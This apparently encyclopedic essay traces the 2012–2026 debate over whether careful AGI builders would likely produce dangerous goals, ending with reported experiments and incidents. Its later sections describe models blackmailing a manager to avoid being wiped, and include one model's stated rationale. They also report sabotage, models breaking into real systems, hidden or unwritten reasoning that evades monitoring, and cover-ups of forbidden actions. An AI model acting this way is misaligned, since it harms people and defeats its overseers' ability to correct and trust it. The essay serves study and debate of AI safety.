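In a democratic system, everyone is on the list and has the same weight. A company could weight people by the number of shares they own, or a dictator could take the whole weight of 1. The engineering would be nearly the same in each case, but Hibbard's assurance about extinction depends on a list that includes everyone. He had told Muehlhauser that some groups wish for the extinction of others, and that designers might have to remove such wishes from the values they give to an AI. If the list contained only one of those groups, its members would have little reason to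 let the designers remove that wish.

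## Attempts to argue that disaster is likely, 2012 and 2013

In March 2012 Muehlhauser told Goertzel that he planned to write up clear arguments for the Scary Idea, or for whatever he still believed after trying. Bostrom's theses support the claim that an AI could have harmful goals. But Goertzel meant to build carefully, so Muehlhauser needed to show that even an AI built by careful people would probably have harmful goals. Several people at or near the institute wrote about this over the next twenty months, starting with a colleague of Muehlhauser's.

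### Concepts a machine could mislearn

On 31 March Kaj Sotala (2012), whom the institute was paying to work on other things, posted a draft called *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* on LessWrong. He quoted Goertzel's complaint about random minds and called it valid. Goertzel had described an AGI that people give a roughly human-like architecture and a goal system that looks Friendly, and then raise with care. Sotala argued that even then there would be "a very large chance" of an unfriendly mind.

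Sotala listed eight premises. People will eventually lose control of the AGI. Its understanding of what they wanted won't help unless that understanding guides its actions, so they need a way to define their intentions and the concepts those intentions contain. Common-sense concepts are complicated, and most have no fully satisfactory definition. An AGI that seems to learn them will most likely mislearn them, because it lacks the built-in biases that make humans generalize from examples in similar ways. It may exploit any difference between its concepts and ours, probably with catastrophic results. People can't check for such differences beforehand, because the AGI's concepts will be hard to read. He thought that even an AGI that shared most of our concepts but defined "time" differently might destroy humanity.

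This is the right kind of argument, because it starts with well-meaning builders and explains how they would fail. Its weakest premise is that the machine would lack human biases. Goertzel wanted a human-like architecture, and a machine that had one would share some of those biases. To cover Goertzel's design, Sotala needed to show that a rough likeness isn't enough. The premise that any difference may be catastrophic also depends heavily on the loss of control. People constantly disagree about what words like "fair" mean, and they survive it partly because nobody has overwhelming power over everyone else.

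One reader objected that existing software copes without sharing our concepts. Google Maps, for example, takes you to a McDonald's when you ask for one. Someone answered that a human travel agent would do much better, and that IBM's question-answering program Watson made up for many bizarre answers with speed. A reader with a background in theoretical computer science thought Sotala had numbered the paragraphs of an informal discussion without defining an AGI. Another participant noted that builders would probably program the machine to ask people for help in interpreting its goals, and that the draft did not deal with this properly.

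A software developer made fun of this style of argument. He pointed out that random code nearly always crashes, so a random mind would probably do nothing. The simplest goal that would let a mind improve itself without destroying itself, he said, might be a broad aversion to harming anything complex, including living things. He called this "Greenpeace by default" and said it was as baseless as the Scary Idea. Another reader replied that living things make the world harder to predict, so an AI with almost any other goal might find it useful to exterminate them.

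A further suggestion looked at many AGIs instead of one. Someone builds an AGI, and either it (or a successor it creates) gains enough control of the world to stop any rivals, or it doesn't and people wait for the next one. Arms races and leaked code would bring new ones quickly. This seems to make disaster likely even if each project is fairly safe, but the arithmetic is less clear-cut. Suppose each AGI has a 2% chance of taking over with bad goals and an 8% chance of taking over with good ones. After 50 AGIs, the chance that one of them has taken over is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The chance that the first to do so has bad goals is

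2 ÷ (2 + 8) = 20%.

Repeated attempts make a takeover nearly certain, but the odds of a bad one still depend on how well people build each machine.

The institute had Sotala's draft of the argument Goertzel wanted. One reader told Sotala that his main point, the difficulty of sharing concepts with a machine, was more or less new and that he should publish it. Sotala later explained that he had not had time to answer all the comments because the institute had "preferred to keep me working on other things for my pay".

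### Judging whose intuitions to trust

On 10 May a LessWrong post called *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* responded to Goertzel's closing remark that both sides felt far more certain than their arguments justified. It suggested that bystanders estimate how reliable each side's intuitions are and weight the two positions accordingly. Goertzel and Muehlhauser could do the same when making important decisions, as if they were bystanders too.

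This method requires some record of how well the intuitions have done before. One participant pointed out that Goertzel had run an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom and thought it had been close to success when the bubble burst. This counts against his optimism about OpenCog. A critic of the institute answered that Goertzel's intuitions at least came from working on an actual design, while the institute's staff reasoned about idealized machines that no real computer could run. Another commenter compared the problem with topology, a branch of mathematics full of results that surprise beginners. Topologists can improve their intuitions by checking them against known examples, but nobody had an AGI to check intuitions against.

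A bystander who followed the advice in 2012 would therefore have had little reason to trust either side much more than the other. Giving similar weight to confident predictions of doom and of benevolence leads to a large estimated risk of disaster, but not the near-certainty Goertzel had objected to.

### Armstrong's case for orthogonality

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* on LessWrong in 2012 and published the final version in *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2013. He wanted to force people who assume that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality to argue for that view. He cited some who already had. András Kornai drew on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's claim that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and Mark Waser thought AIs that began with certain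 mild constraints would all tend toward particular moral systems.

Armstrong conceded that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because of exceptions like those Bostrom had allowed. He defended the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is reasonably simple and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Armstrong's first argument starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which pursues whatever its reward signal measures. AIXI can't exist, but Armstrong imagined asking a designer with the same unlimited resources to plan a machine that could exist and would pursue some goal G. He then listed what someone must believe to deny that an efficient machine could have the goal G. For example, they must believe that human society would fail to design one even if it had a million years and huge resources, and a truthful, powerful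 being threatened to destroy everyone if humans failed.

Armstrong based his argument about machines of roughly human ability on the variety of human motives. Humans have included saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who enjoyed public executions. He argued that if engineers can build a human-level AI at all, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had. In designs with a separate utility function, they could replace one function with another.

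This is a good answer to Goertzel's remark to Muehlhauser that nobody had rigorously argued that a superintelligence devoted to Mickey Mouse was even possible. It is hard to believe that a million years of work under threat of extinction would fail to produce one. But Goertzel had already allowed that orthogonality might hold in principle, and Armstrong did not claim that it could be used to predict what would happen in practice. He wrote in *General purpose intelligence* that a specific team will build the first AIs with specific goals in mind, and that its training methods will probably aim at "a narrow target in the space of goals". For AI designers, he considered the thesis "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so they must work carefully to instill them. He mentioned that a team might install exactly the goals it intended and realize only later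 that they were wrong, but he didn't estimate how often this would happen.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* later criticized Armstrong for moving between two claims. The first was about which agents can exist, and the second was that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. Armstrong presented the second claim as the weaker one, but a reader can easily take it to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the machines people will build, which his arguments don't support.

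### Five theses and a telephone number

In May 2013 Yudkowsky summarized the institute's position on its website, in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). It was close to the list of premises that a donor had requested in 2010. It had references, some of them to Chalmers, Omohundro, Bostrom and Armstrong, but not the probabilities the donor wanted:

1. Intelligence explosion: a sufficiently smart AI can quickly become far smarter.
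2. Orthogonality: Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and final goals.
3. Convergent instrumental goals: most utility functions lead to some of the same instrumental goals.
4. Complexity of value: even an idealized version of human preferences takes a long computer program to describe.
5. Fragility of value: a goal system that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value.

The first three concern how powerful an AI might become and what it might do. In the third, Yudkowsky wrote "most" where Bostrom had written "a wide range", which brought his wording close to the version that Goertzel had said he would reject. He also noted that an AI can always have a final preference against doing some particular thing, and that one that loves you won't take you apart for your atoms. Under complexity of value, he returned to the random mind in more technical language, arguing that a superintelligence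 with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy.

The claim that careful builders will probably fail depends mainly on fragility. Yudkowsky compared it to dialing nine of the ten digits of his telephone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to him. If human values had ten essential parts and builders got each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would get all ten right with a probability of

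0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If the chance of getting each part right is 99%, the chance of getting them all right is about 90%. Fragility can therefore make failure likely even for fairly careful people, but how likely depends on their accuracy, which Yudkowsky did not estimate. People also nearly always reach the right phone number, because they check the digits and redial if they get a stranger. The comparison is frightening only if builders can't correct a mistake after switching the machine on, so the argument still depends on a fast takeoff or an AI that successfully resists correction.

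Fragility also covers futures in which nobody dies. Yudkowsky's example is an alien species that replays one perfect experience because it hardly gets bored. Muehlhauser had given Hibbard a similar example, and neither shows that extinction is likely.

Yudkowsky drew two further conclusions, which he called lemmas. One repeated the lesson of the Golem Genie, that programmers should not write their own list of good-sounding ideas into a self-improving AI. The other was that Friendly AI needs a large but limited amount of extra work, partly because its goals must survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". This gives a second reason to expect careful people to fail. If each modification had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survived all billion would be

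(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 0.37.

To raise that to 99%, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 100 billion. But the calculation assumes that every modification could damage the goals and that nothing repairs the damage. Goertzel designed GOLEM to keep the part that evaluates goals fixed while the rest of the system changed, so that not every modification could damage the goals.

Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger came from projects that skipped the extra work, since they would be faster. He wanted a careful project to have some advantage over its competitors, such as better researchers. The speed of careless projects makes disaster more likely overall, but it doesn't show that careful builders would fail. Goertzel and Pitt had already used similar reasoning to argue for building AGI sooner. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treated the returns an AI would get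 from investing in its own intelligence as a set of open questions. Those returns largely determine how fast a takeoff would be, so the probability of a hard takeoff was also unsettled.

Sotala also returned to the subject that year, surveying proposed remedies with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", a report for the institute. They sorted the remedies into changes to society, constraints on an AGI from outside, and safety built into its design. They discussed AGI researchers' own ideas, including Goertzel's AI Nanny and human-like architectures, as serious options with strengths and weaknesses. The institute's supporters had given such ideas less attention in 2010. But the survey mostly took the risk as its starting point and did not contain the argument Goertzel had asked for.

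### Loosemore and the dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York, criticized one of the institute's favorite examples. Muehlhauser had told a radio audience that a superintelligence programmed to make people happy might sincerely decide to put them all on a dopamine drip. In "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", Loosemore objected that such a machine would have to be clever enough to outwit humanity, yet unable to see that it wasn't making people happy when they begged it to stop. Hibbard had raised much the same objection to Yudkowsky's smiley-face example in 2006.

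Rob Bensinger answered Loosemore in September 2013 with the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Like Muehlhauser in his reply to Hibbard, he argued that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it. He added that programmers must write the machine's goal while it is still a "seed", before it improves itself into a superintelligence. Telling the seed to adopt the right values once it is clever enough would not solve the problem, he argued, because somebody would still have to write code that picks out those values. Sotala had made a similar point in 2012. People get hungry without first asking what evolution intended, he wrote, and if he discovered that he was a robot built by a scientist, he would not take up the scientist's values.

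Bensinger also gave three reasons to expect AGI before anyone knew how to make it Friendly:

- Far more people worked on AGI than on Friendliness.
- Intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, so short-sighted people have more reason to build it, and a slightly faulty design is more likely to keep its intelligence than its good values.
- Engineers can improve intelligence step by step, because the world shows whether a change worked. It is much harder to set up a test that rewards a machine for better answers to moral dilemmas.

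The point about testing is the best new argument. It applies to careful builders as well as careless ones, and it explains why a project could make steady progress on ability while its machine's values stayed wrong. But builders can observe how a machine treats people and correct it, so they get some feedback about values. One of Bensinger's readers gave an example of the false benevolence that Salamon and Bostrom had warned about. If a person presses a button to reward an AI for good behavior, this may work while the AI can't outwit that person. Once it can, it has a reason to behave well only until it can take over the button. Neither the reader nor Bensinger said how often training would produce an AI that cares about the button rather than the behavior.

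Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered an argument he never made, that a machine too stupid to understand us is too stupid to be dangerous. He was asking why a machine would be wildly inconsistent about human happiness but perfectly sensible about everything else, including how to stop people from switching it off. A reader replied that the machine need not be inconsistent. Its real goal might always have been whatever the programmers had mistakenly written, rather than happiness as people understand it, and it could pursue that goal brilliantly.

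The reader was right about a machine with a badly written goal, but Loosemore had a better point about how engineers might avoid writing one. He suggested that the goal itself require the machine to compare each plan with people's own description of what they want, and to stop if the two conflict. Yudkowsky had considered checks of this kind and warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. In a 2014 conference paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore called this whole class of scenarios logically incoherent. In a longer version, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he pointed out that a machine that must ask before it acts would also have to ask before rewiring anyone. Designers would still need to define what counts as an action and what counts as asking about it honestly, but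 that looks like a smaller task than defining everything people value.

Loosemore also thought the institute's scenarios assumed a particular design, in which the machine reasons from explicit goal statements and never doubts its own conclusions. He preferred designs that satisfy a large number of weak constraints, so that no single badly worded goal can ruin everything. He argued that no working general intelligence used the first design, while about seven billion human brains used the second. Humans are good evidence that such minds can be flexible, but much weaker evidence that one would be safe with overwhelming power, since no human has ever had that much.

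### Whether Muehlhauser kept his promise

The institute's leaders came closest to the missing step in conversation. On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed strategy with Karnofsky, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), Steinhardt asks why statistical testing couldn't show that an AI would behave well. Yudkowsky trusted such tests when each new case resembles the old ones. After 1,000 trials without a failure, he would accept that the next has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, which agrees with Laplace's rule:

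(0 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.001.

A machine that becomes superintelligent enters conditions that no one could test beforehand, and every change it makes to its own code might permanently alter its purpose. Yudkowsky said this worry "probably needs to be some kind of additional thesis" and called it the context change thesis.

It answers Goertzel better than the five on the list. Goertzel and Wang wanted to study weak systems first, and if Yudkowsky was right, their results might not carry over to a strong one. Yudkowsky's example was the human appetite, which evolved before there was high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt replied that people "don't go that haywire" in the modern world. Amodei likewise doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody could see exactly how its perception worked, since it could probably understand the limits of its own components. They disagreed about how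 badly a system fails when its surroundings change, and nobody had measured that for anything like an AGI. Yudkowsky did offer one figure, saying that statistical testing could not make a superintelligence even 90% likely to work. But that is compatible with a risk of disaster only slightly above 10%, which would be terrible but not "highly likely".

By the end of 2013, Muehlhauser had not kept his promise. Sotala's draft addressed the right question but remained unfinished, Armstrong's paper was about what was possible, not what was likely, and Yudkowsky listed premises without saying how likely careful builders were to fail. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014), which appeared online on 17 December 2013, was a seven-page introduction for general readers, not the detailed argument that Goertzel had asked for. Muehlhauser could still have made a weaker claim, that disaster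 was plausible enough to justify a great deal of safety research. These texts support that claim fairly well, but he never publicly told Goertzel that it was the one he was left with.

By then the institute was moving its effort to mathematical research on Friendly AI, a change Muehlhauser dated to the beginning of 2013. He told Karnofsky that nobody else would do this work and that academics responded to it better than to writing about strategy. He also expected to learn some things about the danger only "from trying to build the systems", which was similar to what Goertzel and Wang had been telling him.

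## What later argument and evidence say about the disagreements, 2014 to 2026

The dialogues of 2012 left three disagreements open: whether disaster was likely or only possible, whether to rely on a machine's upbringing or on goals specified in advance, and whether a machine that understood human values would act on them. Philosophers took up the first. Researchers could eventually study the other two by experimenting on language models, such as Anthropic's Claude. These models learn by predicting enormous amounts of human text, and their makers then train them further in how to behave.

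### Whether disaster is likely or only possible

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought his two theses to a much larger audience. In his reply the next year, Goertzel tended to accept that self-improving machines are a likely route to superintelligence and that people would find their behavior very hard to predict. He even tended to accept that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals would probably lose those goals eventually if it could modify itself freely. But he doubted that this would end the human race, because he thought nobody could know what an indifferent superintelligence would do. It might go somewhere humans can't detect and leave them alone.

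That is a large concession from someone who relied on a good upbringing. If a machine will probably lose the friendly goals it learned, its upbringing must also influence its later goals to protect people.

Goertzel again objected to arguments about what is possible in principle. He wrote that thermodynamics allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. He also asked what share of possible minds Bostrom meant by a "broad spectrum", since the phrase could mean 90% or 0.01%. Bostrom titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", but in Goertzel's reading he argued only that doom was plausible. Goertzel found no sentence in the book saying that ordinary engineering would probably produce an AGI that kills everyone.

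The chicken example illustrates the gap between possible and likely, but it doesn't show that a dangerous AGI is unlikely. Physicists have a theory by which the chicken's chances are negligible, and nobody has such a theory for the goals of future machines. Goertzel was right that uncertainty doesn't justify assigning a high probability to disaster, but it doesn't justify assigning a low one either.

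Goertzel also made a new argument against goal-content integrity. If one AGI builds only successors that keep its identity and utility function, and a competing AGI builds whatever successor is most powerful, the second has more designs to choose from, so he expected it to win. This is a reason to doubt that the most powerful machines would have fixed goals. But such a contest would eliminate AGIs with a fixed goal of protecting humans as readily as those with a fixed goal of making paperclips.

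Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, questioned whether the argument for danger was even valid. They reconstructed it this way:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" meant something different in each. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because they imagine it having the same general intelligence as humans, but more of it. Orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal.

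Müller and Cannon then tried using one meaning of intelligence throughout. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too, they argued, and orthogonality would need new support. A machine with purely instrumental intelligence seems too limited to escape control. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess better than any human, but it evaluates only positions on the board. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when it starts to think about electricity and off switches. They asked why a robot that can think about those would never consider that some things matter more than winning.

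The best reply is that a machine could examine its goals and still judge them by its own standards. Orthogonality doesn't require a machine to be incapable of examining its goals. When people give up a goal after reflection, it is often because the goal conflicts with something else they care about, and a machine might care about nothing else. Müller and Cannon considered a similar reply, in which a machine has moral insight but no motive to act on it, and said it needed substantial defense. They also thought there were some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, in which case reflection wouldn't protect us. Their paper supports Goertzel's doubts about single-minded machines, at any level of ability, but it doesn't show that a machine able to revise its goals would be safe.

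### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the convergence thesis under an assumption that Goertzel had always rejected, that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random. He used decision theory to work out what such a superintelligence, which he called Sia, would probably do.

Gallow first argued that resources might be useful to Sia if it had them, but that doesn't mean it would be rational to pursue them, as Bostrom's thesis infers. Being a billionaire, for example, would help Gallow achieve his own ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Goertzel had objected to the same inference in 2012, but without an example this clear.

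In Gallow's model, each possible world W has a score D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia's desires. The scores are random. No world has a higher expected score than another, and learning one world's score reveals nothing about the rest. Sia picks the act A with the highest expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ P(W | A) × D(W), summed over the possible worlds W,

where P(W | A) is the probability that W comes about if Sia does A. Gallow proved that in any single decision, Sia is just as likely to prefer one of two acts as the other. With more options, or a series of decisions, he found three biases:

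- Sia favors acts that leave less to chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of possible values for EU(A) is proportional to √(Σ P(W | A)²). An act with one certain outcome gives 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes gives √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5. The wider spread gives the certain act a better chance of coming out on top.
- Sia tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose prize a or b, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. It will change only if changing and getting a is its favorite of the three outcomes. If all the scores come from the same distribution, the chance of that is one in three, so Sia keeps its desires two times in three.
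- Sia favors choices that lead to more choices. Suppose it sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize has a one-in-ten chance of being its favorite, so nine times in ten it waits.

Gallow found no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. The bias toward further choices can make survival less likely. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and then face the same choice again, it will tend to play. He called the convergence thesis "mostly false" and thought the biases at best weakly supported the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

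A critic can object that real goals have more structure than Sia's. A machine that wants digits of pi prefers more digits to fewer in nearly every situation, so extra computing power is reliably useful to it. Sia, whose desires are random, might prefer a world with a million digits to an otherwise identical world with two million. Some of Gallow's own results also allow for convergence. Suppose that Sia has 100 plans, each equally likely to be its favorite, and that 90 of them begin with acquiring computing power. Sia then has a 90% chance of starting that way, even though it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

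When critics questioned his assumptions in an online discussion of a draft, Gallow answered that he had picked the most natural distribution he could find and asked which one they would use instead. Bostrom's supporters need to answer that question before they can call any behavior likely. Gallow's result favors Goertzel on the step from useful goals to probable behavior, and it gives Muehlhauser some support on goal-content integrity. It applies to machines of any ability, but only if their desires are random. Gallow set aside the possibility that a machine trained for a task will probably want to do that task, though that is much closer to how people build AI. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* instead examines what it means for an action to promote a goal, and finds that two existing accounts of promotion don't support a dangerous form of convergence.

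Muehlhauser's example was an AGI bent on solving the Riemann hypothesis, and in *Superintelligence* Bostrom described one that turned the solar system into computing hardware to do it. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets computers check each step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

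Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof shows that an AI can help solve this problem without taking over anything. It doesn't test Muehlhauser's prediction about a machine whose only final goal is to solve it, because Claude worked with a mathematician and had no such goal.

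### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main argument is roughly this:

1. Engineers grow modern AI by training it, instead of writing its reasoning themselves, so they don't choose its goals directly.
2. Training selects for good behavior during training. Many different goals could produce that behavior, and the AI will probably end up with goals its makers didn't intend.
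3. A superintelligence with such goals would have other uses for the resources people need to live, and people would lose any conflict with it.
4. Its makers would have no chance to correct the mistake and try again.

This comes much closer than Bostrom's theses to what Goertzel had asked for, because it gives a reason why careful builders would fail. As a reader of Goertzel's response to the book pointed out, the claim is also limited to superintelligence made with anything like current techniques. But unintended goals lead to near-certain extinction only if almost all of them are lethal and no earlier, weaker system reveals the problem in time.

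Critics still disagreed about how complete the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that AI safety had no standard argument to respond to, though they thought this book came closest. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing and said they never fully explained some of its premises.

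Goertzel wrote that his core answer had not changed and repeated his objection to the random-mind argument. That objection is a weak reply to the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about trained machines whose makers mean well. Goertzel also argued that a mind able to improve itself into a superintelligence would naturally tend toward nuance and away from the obsessive pursuit of one goal. He cited mammals as evidence, because they are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate. But mammals also depend on parental care, so evolution may have given them compassion for reasons that don't apply to machines.

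Goertzel's other evidence was that companies can meaningfully influence language models through training. He took this to show that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal in practice, but it shows something closer to the opposite. If further training can change a model's values without much changing its abilities, then different values can go with the same level of intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis implies. The evidence does support his older and more useful claim that people can shape a machine's values by teaching it.

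A stronger reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who makes this argument because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. He quit his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

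These are opinions, and Yudkowsky still fears that developers will run out of time to learn from mistakes. But the smooth progress they are based on is evidence against an early hard takeoff, which the 2010 argument depended on. It supports Goertzel's expectation of gradual progress toward human-level machines. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after that, when AI does most of the research on its own successors.

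### Upbringing and specified goals

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one version, a model has the goal of serving American interests. It reads emails showing that new managers with different priorities are about to wipe it, and that Kyle, who will carry out the wipe, is having an affair. The model can let the wipe happen or blackmail Kyle to prevent it. The test measures whether a model will resist replacement when its makers' plans conflict with the goal it was given.

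In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. They averaged its results over three kinds of misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
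| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with discussion of values | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of AI advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because, unlike in the test, a human faces the ethical problem and Claude only helps the person think it through. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much material resembling the test, and Claude also did better on a broader check of its behavior. Training directly on situations like the test is less reliable. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 that way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

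Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results favor Goertzel and Wang on the value of education. A model learned more from examples that included reasons than from examples of correct behavior alone, as one might expect with a child. But the constitution is also a written statement of values, which Goertzel had thought nobody should try to produce. It is far less precise than the specification the institute wanted, but it still helped, and it worked together with teaching.

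The experiments also bear on whether machines develop the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they had to prevent their decommissioning because it would end their ability to serve American interests. Nobody had told them to value survival, and they had no rival AIs to compete with. This seems to support Muehlhauser, but Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in fiction often do. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, and training on better stories reduced blackmail. A model may therefore protect its goal partly because its training text describes machines that do so.

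Either explanation is compatible with Omohundro's claim that these tendencies appear unless designers counteract them. Training counteracted this one quite well and also gave the model a reason to accept replacement. After the training on advice, the model reasoned that managers were entitled to change direction even if that conflicted with its current goals.

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that giving up a goal doesn't make an agent fail to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This supports Wang, who expected goals to change with experience. The best reply is Muehlhauser's point about the Mickey Mouse machine, that an agent judges a change in advance, by the goal it still has. Gallow's Sia compares its options before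 any change, and usually keeps its desires.

It is uncertain how widely the training results apply. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they say that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account of alignment training at the same company, Anthropic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carry over to new situations much better than others, while Lindsey was describing the company's wider experience, including with stronger models.

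Lindsey mentions cases in which AI systems attacked real people and computer systems. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. This is a mild version of what Yudkowsky feared in 2013, when he argued that good behavior under test conditions might not survive a change of conditions. The incidents support his view of how training can fail, but people noticed them and could investigate them, and in his argument about superintelligence he assumed that people could not.

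Investigation may also become harder. A reader of the Muehlhauser and Wang dialogue suggested that builders could raise an AGI more safely than parents raise a child because they could watch its thoughts. Developers already read the reasoning that models write out. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If they succeed, builders will still have the advantage over parents that the reader described.

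### Knowing human values and acting on them

Hibbard had expected capable machines to learn human values. As late as 2019, according to Transformer, leading AI researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand those values. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, which teaches nothing about what people care about. Language models learn from human writing instead, and Garriga-Alonso says they now understand human values "fairly innately". Hibbard's expectation proved right well before any machine became superintelligent.

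Muehlhauser had replied that capability does not imply motivation, and the blackmail tests support him. In one transcript published by Kutasov and colleagues, the model wrote that using Kyle's affair as leverage could be considered blackmail and was an ethical gray area, but decided to do it because the stakes were high. It recognized the ethical problem without needing an explanation, and this didn't stop it. Lindsey also reports that AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Those systems presumably had some information that people would disapprove, so the evidence isn't limited to fictional tests.

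But Hibbard also planned to build the values one machine had learned into a more powerful one, and the experiments are more favorable to this part of his plan. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They had Claude rewrite each piece of advice in the training examples to fit the constitution better. Misconduct was about 1% with this step and 19% without it, so Claude's understanding of the written values helped to produce a model that acted on them.

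The researchers also tried selecting good examples with a preference model, a program trained to score answers roughly as people would. This worked worse than the plain refusals that had left misconduct at 15%. They think the preference model scored answers poorly in situations where an AI acts by itself, because those situations differed from the conversations it was trained on. Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard about this failure in *Magical Categories*.

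A model can describe the character its makers want without fully adopting it, and models' knowledge of the constitution also did not consistently match their behavior. Models that could recall more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, which suggests that learning about good values can give a model some motivation to act on them. But these models had usually trained on more text about the constitution, so better recall may not have caused the better behavior. In other runs, training by reward improved recall without improving models' answers to open-ended questions about their values. Some models also gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

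For present models, the evidence favors Hibbard's view that machines can learn human values and Muehlhauser's view that learning them is not enough. It also suggests that engineers can use training to narrow the gap between knowing those values and acting on them. To extend these findings to a superintelligence, researchers would need a way to tell whether it cares about people or only knows what they want to see. Kutasov and colleagues used models that finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail tests, so the models could not have learned about the tests from that training. A later model may recognize such a test and be able to produce the answer that passes.
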